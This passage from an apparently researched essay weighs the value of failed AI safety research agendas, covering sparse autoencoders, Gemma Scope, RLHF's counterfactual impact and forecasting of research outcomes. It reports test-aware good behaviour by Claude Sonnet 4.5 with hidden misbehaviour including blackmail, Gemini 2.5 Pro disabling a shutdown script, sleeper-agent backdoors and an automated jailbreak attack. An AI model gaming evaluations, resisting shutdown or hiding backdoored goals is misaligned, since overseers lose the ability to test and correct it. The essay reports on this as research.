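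Schaeffer and colleagues describe a pessimistic result that spread in this way. A paper in *Nature* and several conference papers showed that AI models deteriorate quickly when trained on the output of earlier models. Later work, some of it by members of Schaeffer's team, found that the experiments had trained each new model only on the latest model's output. Models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data hardly deteriorated. In 2026 Lee still cited the *Nature* paper for the claim that training on generated text leads to collapse, without mentioning the dispute.

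It is harder to establish how long a mistaken negative result holds a field back. An Alignment Forum post is titled *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, but a commenter listed several advances in the theory since about 2016, including regularities in how performance grows with scale and an account of how infinitely wide networks behave.

Knowing why a method failed can also lead to new work. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed why recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, had trouble learning connections between distant steps. The signal that adjusts the weights faded as it passed back through the sequence. Other researchers then knew what to fix, and three years later Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, which they designed to keep the signal from fading.

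## What is left of an abandoned agenda in tools and people?

Publishing a failure can stop other researchers from repeating it, but an agenda also leaves behind software, data, techniques, concepts, and researchers with new skills. When an agenda misses its main aim, its defenders often point to these by-products as proof that the money was well spent. Even impressive by-products count in the agenda's favour only if nobody would have produced them, or something as good, without it.

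### JumpReLU, from image classifiers to sparse autoencoders

Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed raising the cut-off from zero to a small positive number κ:

J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

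They meant this as a defence against adversarial examples, and hoped that suppressing weak signals would dampen the effect of an attacker's changes. Adversarial training was expensive, but anybody could swap the new function into a finished network without retraining it. A larger κ gave more protection and cost some accuracy on ordinary images. They tested one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew everything about it:

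| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, ReLU | 94.31% | 0.37% |
| Ordinary training, JumpReLU | 92.58% | 0.95% |
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 93.72% | 60.43% |
| Adversarial training, JumpReLU | 93.01% | 67.89% |

JumpReLU added about seven points to a network that had already undergone adversarial training and did almost nothing for one that hadn't. The attack used only seven steps, and in a further test an attacker who used more could do as well as against an unprotected network. Erichson and colleagues acknowledged that large enough changes would break the defence.

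Five years later, JumpReLU solved a problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's encoder should give a feature a high value when its concept is present and zero when it isn't, but interference often leaves a small positive value. Suppose a feature gets 3.0 when its concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU keeps both values. Subtracting 0.5 from both before applying ReLU removes the 0.4 but also cuts the 3.0 to 2.5, so the SAE reconstructs the activation too weakly. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.4 to zero and leaves the 3.0 unchanged.

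Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own threshold θ and trained the thresholds along with everything else. Their loss was the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features. Training needs to know how the loss changes when θ moves slightly, and for almost any single activation it doesn't change at all. Averaged over many activations, though, a slightly higher threshold does switch the feature off in some cases. The researchers worked out the slope of the average loss:

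slope = (error added by switching the feature off at its threshold − λ) × (how often its value falls near the threshold)

A feature's threshold rises when its weakest activations reduce the error by less than λ, the penalty for keeping a feature active. The team estimated the slope from the values in a narrow window around each threshold.

On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as the best rival designs that used as many features, and people found their features about as easy to interpret. The team called this a mild improvement. Google DeepMind then used JumpReLU in its public collections of SAEs.

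A defender of robustness research could claim some credit for this, but the function is older than its name. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that it had already appeared in a paper on autoencoders, *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014). That paper proposed the function to separate selecting which features to use from setting how strongly to use them, since each unit was doing both. The same separation is why the function helps SAEs. DeepMind had also reached an equivalent function through a different design, the gated SAE. SAE researchers probably owe the name to robustness research and could have had the function without it.

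### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

The SAE agenda left a tool that would probably not exist without it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for some layers of a third. The main release contained over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations. They gave the SAEs away because few researchers outside companies could afford to train so many.

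Anybody can look up features from the first Gemma Scope collection on the website Neuronpedia and read automatic descriptions of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) credits that collection with enabling research on hallucination, on extracting secrets from models, and on training safer models. In one hallucination project, researchers found features that seemed to be active on a name only if the model could recall facts about it, and others that were active only if it couldn't. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't have one, or respond that it didn't have the answer to an easy question.

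Critics of SAEs also used Gemma Scope, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, when they challenged the critics' steering results in 2026. Because Gemma Scope's SAEs were public, the two could check the critics' verdict without training their own.

They also pointed out that a convenient tool can affect a test. Wu and colleagues had used SAEs that Neuronpedia had already annotated, and these happened to keep many features active at once. Earlier research had suggested that easy-to-interpret features are most useful for steering in SAEs that keep few active. The number of active features could have explained the poor scores, but Jørgensen and Hansen found good steering features in both kinds of SAE.

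DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, then released a second, much larger collection of SAEs in December. The collection covers all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, and the team stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. The forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities and expresses hope that others will still find the tools useful. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the release to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complicated behaviour. The team also used a training method that fixes some flaws researchers had found in the first collection. DeepMind still put substantial resources into supplying SAEs after it had stopped treating better ones as a research goal.

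Neuronpedia was announced in March 2024 as a platform for sparse autoencoder (SAE) research, according to the bibliography of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). By mid-2026, it had grown beyond that purpose and also offered tools such as Circuit Tracer and Assistant Axis. Assistant Axis seems to come from a project that looked for what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant and found a single direction in its activations, without needing an SAE.

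### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran the alignment tests it had used on earlier models, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The results were therefore little evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

A small team led by Jack Lindsey fixed this with a steering vector. As Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described it, they took the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on one such as "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

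v = activation on the test prompt − activation on the real-user prompt

x′ = x − c · v

Here x is an activation during the test, x′ is its replacement, and c sets the strength of the change. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

The 8% is an imperfect measure of how the model would behave if it thought nobody was testing it. The steering only partly removed the problem, and the vector might contain other concepts, some related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then cause bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, a possibility Google DeepMind raised but didn't think had happened. The choice of vector also mattered, because many vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it resort to blackmail. If researchers picked whichever one produced the most misbehaviour, the result would mean little, and Lindsey thought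 it would be wrong to optimise for the misbehaviour rate.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. DeepMind's researchers wrote that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one. Although the project explained very little about the model, they still thought interpretability researchers were the best people for the job because they were used to working with a model's internals.

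Lindsey's career supports part of this. In October 2024 he was the first author of a paper on sparse crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that reads several layers at once, and a year later he was using a much simpler tool on an urgent practical problem. He would have known from the earlier work that concepts often correspond to directions in a model's activations, and how to intervene on one. But Lieberum and colleagues list steering vectors among the techniques that came before SAEs, so a researcher could have learned this skill without the SAE agenda. The case is good evidence that interpretability research produced useful people, but much weaker evidence that the large effort on SAEs did. DeepMind's team also used the case to argue for its own new direction.

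### Where people and ideas went

MIRI's 2017 programme left almost no published techniques, but some of MIRI's staff have worked elsewhere for years, and some of its ideas have long been in use there. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI in 2020 on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for or another goal that happened to earn the same rewards. The term comes from a 2019 paper he wrote with four others, including Scott Garrabrant of the agent foundations team. MIRI reported that in 2020 he was also mentoring Mark Xu, who wrote an essay on whether ordinary training produces deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because it detects that it is in training.

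Hubinger later joined Anthropic, and in January 2024 he was the lead author of a paper on "sleeper agents", language models that the researchers had trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A related worry, that models behave differently in tests, arose with Sonnet 4.5 without anyone having planted the behaviour. Google DeepMind noted that people had theorised about this for years but had seen little of it before 2025. The worry about deception also influenced the case for SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues cited an essay by Hubinger when they listed the hoped-for uses of interpretability, which included preventing deception by AI agents.

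It is harder to say which agenda produced the idea of inner alignment. Hubinger's public work in 2020 mostly concerned ordinary machine learning, not the new foundations that MIRI's leaders were then trying to build. MIRI also warned that its publications did not represent its research as a whole. The idea may therefore have been a by-product of employing curious people rather than of the programme that failed.

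Buck Shlegeris, another member of MIRI's staff, helped found Redwood Research and co-wrote its 2022 paper on the injury classifier. In December 2025 Google DeepMind listed him first among the people who had made its points about pragmatic interpretability earlier. It also thanked Lawrence Chan, another co-author of the classifier paper, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised the project. These researchers had seen an ambitious project fall short and were urging others to test their methods on concrete tasks, although their experience at Redwood may not be the reason.

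Researchers who had worked on image classifiers later applied their experience to language models. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many published defences, and Zico Kolter, known for defences with mathematical guarantees, helped develop an automated attack on chatbots. It used gradients, as attacks on images do, to find strings of text that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. That October, OpenAI put Aleksander Madry, whose group had developed the best-known form of adversarial training, in charge of a new team that assessed its models for dangerous capabilities. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024.

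These careers are the easy ones to follow. MIRI didn't name the staff who left its main programme in 2020 or say where they went. Someone who left AI safety, or spent the next three years learning a different field, won't turn up in a search for former MIRI researchers with influential papers. The people who do turn up may also have been exceptional when they arrived, in which case their later success reflects the agenda's hiring more than its training.

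### Do by-products redeem an agenda?

Almost any funded agenda leaves something useful. Ten capable people working for three years will write code, coin terms and learn skills, even if the idea they are working on is hopeless. Because a poor agenda is nearly as likely to produce by-products as a good one, their existence hardly changes the odds that the agenda was good. They count in its favor only if they are worth more than what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere.

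Researchers could have taken JumpReLU from the 2014 paper and learned to steer models without training SAEs. Gemma Scope is more clearly a product of the SAE agenda, since nobody would have trained hundreds of SAEs without that agenda. But its value depends on how useful SAEs are. If they are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, the collection is valuable and the agenda partly achieved its original aim. If they aren't, the collection is mostly useful as a well-documented way to demonstrate that. Its value therefore can't be counted separately from the agenda's results.

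Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope to make other people's research easier, so DeepMind could fairly have counted that benefit when deciding to build it. Erichson and colleagues could not have known in 2019 that their function would end up in SAEs, so that use doesn't make their decision any better. Crediting them for it would be outcome bias again, this time in the agenda's favour. A funder who wanted tools or trained researchers all along should also have asked whether paying for them directly would be cheaper.

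An abandoned agenda can also leave researchers with bad habits. Google DeepMind admitted to a strong bias towards "fancy" techniques that are satisfying to work on, and its researchers used to believe that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. Someone trained to trust only internal evidence might have spent months on a question that these researchers later settled by rewriting a prompt. They wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after they had told it to allow the shutdown. Looking inside a model that large takes a lot of resources, so they read its written reasoning first. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made the priority clear in the prompt, it always complied.

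Teaching can pass these habits on to people who never joined the original agenda. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that ARENA, a course that trains AI safety researchers, will update its exercises to use the new SAEs. That is sensible if students also learn when a linear probe does better. Otherwise, some will start their careers with the same assumption about SAEs that DeepMind spent a year unlearning.

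Researchers cite the tools they reuse but rarely write about losing a year to an inherited assumption, and DeepMind's public account of its own mistakes is an exception. A list of by-products therefore makes an agenda look better than it was. People usually compile these lists by starting with a successful idea, such as JumpReLU, and tracing it back to its source, which makes the problem worse.

A fairer test would be to start with all the papers on defences that Gilmer and colleagues counted, look for later uses of each outside robustness research, and do the same for a similar number of papers from another field in the same years. Nobody seems to have done this, so there is no way to tell whether JumpReLU is typical of the field's work or one of the few pieces that found a later use.

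## What would the researchers have done instead?

Judging an agenda's findings requires considering what would have happened without it, just as judging its tools and trained people does. If ten people spend three years on an idea that fails, the loss is whatever they would have achieved in that time otherwise, which could be a great deal or nothing.

### Three guesses

An agenda's counterfactual value is the difference between two worlds:

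counterfactual value = V(world with the agenda) − V(world without it)

Reviewers can observe at least some of what happened when researchers pursued the agenda, but they have to guess what would have happened otherwise. They have to guess what the next-best project was, how many of the same people would have worked on it (some might never have entered the field), and how many of the agenda's findings other people would have made anyway.

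Suppose ten researchers spend a year each on an agenda and together produce 10 units of value for AI safety. On the next-best project, each would have produced 1.2 units. If all ten would have worked on that project, they would have produced 12 units without the agenda, so the agenda lost 2. If half of them would never have entered the field, the others would have produced only 6 units, so the same agenda gained 4. In this example, the agenda loses value only if more than five in six of its researchers would have worked on the alternative.

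Now suppose that people outside the agenda would have found some of the same things in the course of other work. The calculation becomes

counterfactual value = 10 − 12s − f

where s is the share of the researchers who would have worked on the alternative and f is the number of units that outsiders would have found.

| Share who would have worked on the alternative | Outsiders would have found nothing | Outsiders would have found 3 units | Outsiders would have found 5 units |
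| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Half | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| None | +10 | +7 | +5 |

The formula gives a discovery the same value whether it comes early or late, which is rarely accurate. If outsiders would have made a discovery two years later, the agenda deserves credit for making it two years sooner. Those two years may be worth little, or nearly everything if people need the result before somebody builds a dangerous system.

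A negative figure doesn't show that anyone chose badly, because the researchers couldn't know what would have happened without the agenda either. To fault them, a critic has to show that the alternative looked better at the time. Hindsight makes this harder, since the alternative that comes to mind is usually one that later did well.

### The last recruits

Critics often say that a field put too much work into an agenda, which is a claim about the last people to join it. Suppose 30 researcher-years go into an agenda, and the same people would have produced one unit of output per researcher-year elsewhere.

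| Researcher-years | Value from the agenda | Value elsewhere | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ten | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Next ten | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Last ten | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| All thirty | 31 | 30 | +1 |

The world is slightly better with this agenda than without it, but it would be 9 units better still if the agenda had stopped growing at ten researchers. A defender who lists everything the agenda achieved and a critic who calls it too big can both be right, because the defender is talking about the bottom row and the critic about the two rows above.

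Smith and colleagues made the critic's kind of claim when they speculated in 2025 that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The features found in small models in 2023 aren't evidence against this, because a few researchers found them before most of the others started working on SAEs. The claim also doesn't imply that interpretability would have been better off without SAEs.

Returns don't always fall as an agenda grows. A public collection such as Gemma Scope is of no use until a team has put in a lot of work, so the people who finish it may add more than the people who started it. Kitcher's case for spreading effort also implies that the first people to move to a rival approach with almost nobody working on it may produce far more than the average researcher. Nobody seems to have estimated a table like this one for any AI safety agenda. Without one, calling an agenda "over-invested" is a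 guess about researchers' output, even though a reviewer could, in principle, go through their papers one by one.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

A large agenda might also do harm by keeping people away from better ideas (crowding out). The ideal experiment would remove the leading figures from some fields at random and track who moved in. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the deaths of leading scientists as a substitute for random removal.

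They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, or "stars", and picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper a star's own laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life, an algorithm searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers on very similar topics. Each resulting group of papers counted as one subfield, for a total of 3,076. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by stars who hadn't died, matched by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. They excluded the stars' own papers from the counts so that a death couldn't lower the total just by ending that person's output.

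In simplified form, they then calculated

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1

Suppose output falls from 100 papers to 90 in a subfield where the star lived, and from 100 to 97.7 in one where the star died. The estimated effect of the death is 97.7/90 − 1, or about +8.6%, even though both subfields shrank. This matters because most of the subfields studied were already past their peak.

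| Papers by | Effect of the star's death |
| --- | --- |
| Former co-authors of the star | −20.7% |
| Everybody else | +8.6% |
| Both together | +5.2% (imprecise) |

Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the gain among everyone else made up for their decline. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They addressed the subfield's usual questions but drew on newer work, and most didn't cite the star. Most of their authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

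The stars don't seem to have deliberately excluded these outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on National Institutes of Health panels that recommend grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge an eminent figure, since most of the newcomers arrived in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Fewer also seemed to come where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals, though these differences weren't always statistically significant.

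This is good evidence that a dominant group can keep new ideas out of a subfield, but much weaker evidence that this harms science as a whole, because the newcomers' total output didn't rise. They wrote these papers instead of others they would have written elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable those would have been. An earlier version of the study concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". The published version draws no policy conclusion and notes that control by a few people may help a new field, because it lets everyone build on shared assumptions.

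That caveat applies directly to AI safety, and there are other reasons not to carry the numbers over. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Theirs had more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals, so somebody was always available to move in. They also measured deterrence, whereas an AI safety agenda probably crowds out others mainly by attracting people. Gilmer and colleagues suspected that easily computed scores had done this in robustness research. The finding about total output carries over best. Established researchers who move into a topic mostly shift effort from another topic, which suggests that the share s is high for people already working on AI safety. It provides little evidence about newcomers who would otherwise have done something else entirely.

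### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016, has attempted this kind of calculation in public. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the original model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots, and critics in the safety community complained that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. But their complaint, like the others, depends on what would have happened without RLHF.

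Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF about two months after ChatGPT came out. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it was possible so that people would move on to harder methods that build on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He thought that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He later added a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

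The most persistent critic in the comments, almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. He counted only one other laboratory, Anthropic, as having its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

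He also argued that people who worked on RLHF couldn't say the harm would have happened anyway, because they had told him the work was worth doing on the grounds that it might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do it sooner or later, and that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. This is consistent, but it reduces the benefits as well as the harms, because if RLHF was coming anyway, the early work was worth only what people did with the extra time.

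Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start working on language models of a modest size, but they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. He conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that succeed with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. No other part of the discussion names a next-best project. The calculation depends on the value of that project, which neither man tried to estimate.

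They made more progress estimating the harm. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano had called the $10 billion "totally unreasonable", but he found it plausible as a share of so large a total. He thought a rise of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money was more directly aimed at advanced AI than most and because ChatGPT had set Microsoft and Google racing each other. Another commenter thought Habryka's investment total was far too high. If so, the same $10 billion would be a larger share, and not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by longer.

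Both ranges are for the release of ChatGPT, while the few days in Christiano's footnote are for his own work over four years. Quoting "days" against "months" from this discussion therefore compares figures for two different things.

Christiano also objected that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else that mattered each get so much credit, the credit will add up to many times the total. A commenter pointed out that this isn't always a mistake. If two people found a company that neither could have founded alone, each has a counterfactual value equal to the whole company, so their values add up to twice what the company is worth. Conversely, if two teams would each have made the same discovery, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses the discovery. Counterfactual values of separate teams therefore can't be added up to give the value of an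 agenda.

A few weeks after the post, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which soon began behaving aggressively towards users. Relying on somebody's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka took its behaviour as a sign of what products would have been like with the next-best method. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly, and that users had manipulated it by exploiting its ability to search the web.

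Christiano preferred to compare two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and thought the difference was modest. But OpenAI seems to have trained the model without RLHF on answers that human reviewers had rated highest. So the comparison may show that a particular training algorithm mattered little, but not what would have happened if nobody had worked on learning from human ratings.

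### Historians and the missing world

In *What Is History?* (1961), the historian E. H. Carr dismissed speculation about what might have happened as a parlour game. Defenders of such speculation reply that anyone who says one event caused another already implies that things would have gone differently without the first, so a historian who refuses to discuss alternatives still assumes them without saying so.

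Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which gives historians of science evidence about what would have happened otherwise that historians of wars and elections mostly lack. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern. He thought that many scientists credited with a sole discovery had rivals close behind, who stopped when they saw they had been beaten. On this view, most individual scientists mainly make discoveries happen sooner. The evidence is limited because a list of shared discoveries can't include anything that only one person would ever have found.

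Working scientists also disagree about whether others would have made the same discoveries. The head of a Toronto laboratory, in *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, found it hard to believe that others wouldn't have discovered the double helix within a year or two of Watson and Crick, and he thought the same of his own best-known work. He had evidence of this for one of his findings. In the 1990s his team unexpectedly found a protein associated with the prostate in breast tissue, and scientists who later sequenced breast cancer cells found abundant traces of it without looking for it. But Marder (2015), in *Lost voices*, compares scientists who die young to singers, in that nobody else will produce the work they would have done.

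These opinions may concern different things. The structure of DNA was there for anyone to find, but which questions a field asks, and in what order, depends more on who is in it. Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) imagines that Charles Darwin drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*. Bowler argues that scientists would still have accepted evolution in the nineteenth century, but would have recognised the importance of natural selection only decades later. Readers have to trust his judgement of how dozens of Victorians would have behaved, which gets harder with each further step from the drowning. It is much safer to claim that somebody else was close to a result, because rivals leave drafts, talks and papers as evidence.

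### What nobody can test about the three cases

Two groups published similar work on SAEs in language models in 2023, so someone would almost certainly have tried them even if one of the groups had never existed. It is less clear how far the agenda would have grown without the backing of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepMind's interpretability team thinks its progress could have been much faster, but that is a guess about a team with the same skills and different habits. An experiment would need people who know interpretability well but don't know how SAEs turned out, and there are probably few of them left. No one can say how many people joined AI safety because SAEs excited them. Researchers could survey them, but they would be recalling their motives with the outcome in mind.

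For adversarial robustness, the share s may be low if the units measure safety alone. Many of the researchers were in ordinary machine learning and would probably have worked on something else there. The agenda could then have diverted a lot of effort within machine learning but very little from AI safety. A reviewer could check part of this by looking at what the same people worked on before and after. But nobody can find out whether researchers would have turned to realistic attackers sooner if the standard problem had never caught on. Without it, they might have had no common problem and learned less about testing defences.

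MIRI's researchers probably had the fewest substitutes. No other group seems to have been close to logical induction in 2016, so almost all of whatever value it has is counterfactual, although the reviewers doubted how much value it has for safety. The agenda may also have displaced less other work than critics assume. When Abram Demski lost his post in 2024, he continued roughly the same research on less money, so closing the programme didn't free him for a different project.

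Critics who think MIRI diverted talented people from experimental work need to know what that work would have been. Today's experiments on today's models are not a fair comparison for the 2014 agenda, because nobody could have run them in 2014.

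## How can a reviewer find out what was foreseeable at the time?

A reviewer can learn much about what people could have known when they chose an agenda from the proposals, papers, forum posts and emails they left. The agenda's counterfactual value is harder to judge and will always be partly a guess, because nobody can rerun the past ten years without it. Many reviewers instead start from the failure and look back for warnings, and like Fischhoff's students, they tend to find them.

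### A review in five steps

A fairer review starts at the decision and keeps the outcome out of sight for as long as possible.

1. Choose one decision and its date. "The agenda" covers dozens of choices by different people, and a funder who renewed a grant in 2022 knew things that the founder didn't know in 2019.
2. Collect only documents from before that date. Later recollections can help a reviewer find documents but can't replace them. Authors sometimes edit web pages and forum posts, so an archived copy is safer.
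3. List the reasons people gave for the choice and every objection anyone raised, including the ones that turned out not to matter.
4. Give this file to judges who know the subject but not the outcome. Ask how likely the agenda was to succeed and whether they would have made the same choice.
5. Do the same for agendas of the same period that succeeded, without telling the judges which are which.

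The fourth step is the hardest in a small field, because the judges must not know the outcome. Fischhoff found that telling people to ignore it hardly helps. A reviewer can recruit people from a neighbouring field, or remove the names and describe the method in general terms, though the judges then lose some of the detail an expert would have used. It is also worth giving the same file to people who know the outcome, because the gap between the two groups would show roughly how much to correct the informed judges.

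The fifth step, checking whether successful agendas had the same fault, is easy to skip. Suppose that 8 of 10 failed agendas had grown large without ever comparing their method with a simple alternative. If 7 of 10 successful agendas had done the same, finding this fault raises the chance that an agenda will fail only from 50% to 53%. If just 2 of the 10 successes had the fault, the chance rises to 80%. AI safety has too few agendas for figures like these to be precise, but a reviewer who looks at even three or four successes will learn whether a supposed warning sign was also common among them.

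### How well do grant reviewers predict results?

A critic who says that experts should have known an agenda would fail assumes that experts can usually predict such failures. The largest body of evidence on this comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has panels of scientists score grant applications, and researchers have compared the scores with what the grants produced.

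Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which found that peer-review scores predict a grant's impact. The study covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar track records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, because the original study included many with scores too poor to win funding today. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. It predicted whether a grant would end up in the more cited half with an AUROC of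 0.54, where chance is 0.5. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced nothing that anyone cited.

The two analyses are compatible. Narrowing the range of scores weakens almost any correlation, and reviewers can recognise a poor proposal even if they can't rank the good ones. Citations are also a crude measure of what a grant achieved, and the NIH may have improved some projects before funding them. The second analysis is still more relevant here, because an agenda that attracted dozens of capable researchers was probably a serious proposal, and its critics claim that experts could have ranked it below other serious proposals.

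### How well do people and AI models predict experiments?

An experiment has a clearer result than a grant. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked experts and non-experts to forecast the results of a large online experiment, which compared 18 ways of getting nearly 10,000 participants to work harder at a task. As a group, the experts were more accurate than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 18 treatments by effectiveness. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or experience of the topic weren't more accurate than other experts.

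In 2019 Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt launched a website where researchers can collect forecasts before a study's results come in. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the site's first 100 projects, which had 53,298 forecasts, and had results for 66 of them. The average forecast predicted the results well, although people expected larger effects than the studies found. Expertise in the field made no difference to accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A reviewer should therefore prefer the average of many early opinions to that of one eminent or very confident person.

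The results of AI research may be even harder to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 language processing researchers to judge 45 pairs from topics they worked on or had read about widely. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it.

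| Who predicted | Correct on the 45 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given relevant papers | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance. The average expert matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people guessing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The difference between the experts and the model is very uncertain because it comes to only seven of 45 pairs. The best experts' 60% also overstates their ability, since Wen and colleagues could identify them only by using the same test. Some of the experts' errors followed a pattern, as they often preferred the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

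The experiment is evidence against the claim that any competent researcher would have seen which of two respectable methods would do better. It doesn't show that expertise is worthless. Nine minutes with a summary is much less than a funder or a new recruit would spend, and conference papers leave out most of the hopeless ideas that an expert would reject at once.

AI models have since improved at this but are still far from reliable. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on 288 changes that AI models had proposed to working machine learning programs. The five models had to predict each new score from the code. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). It scored 0.94 on a task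 about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes in score. These were small, self-contained tasks where the predictor could read every line of code, so predicting how a multi-year agenda will turn out must be much harder.

Access to earlier results makes it much easier to foresee how new experiments will turn out. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes tests on more than 2,600 experiments from nine AI projects. Models that had learned from earlier experiments in a project ranked new ones more accurately, and lessons from three projects also helped with a fourth. Adding this knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching to another model. If people are similar, an insider who had seen many failed runs could foresee much that an outsider could not, so a reviewer has to say which of them they are judging.

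A reviewer could also give the file on a past decision to a model whose training ended before the outcome. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they tested GPT-4.1 on ideas published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the results. But older models have less knowledge and reason worse. GPT-3.5, whose data ended in 2021, reached only 53.7% after the same fine-tuning that took GPT-4.1 to 77% on the full set of pairs.

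### Which critics do people remember?

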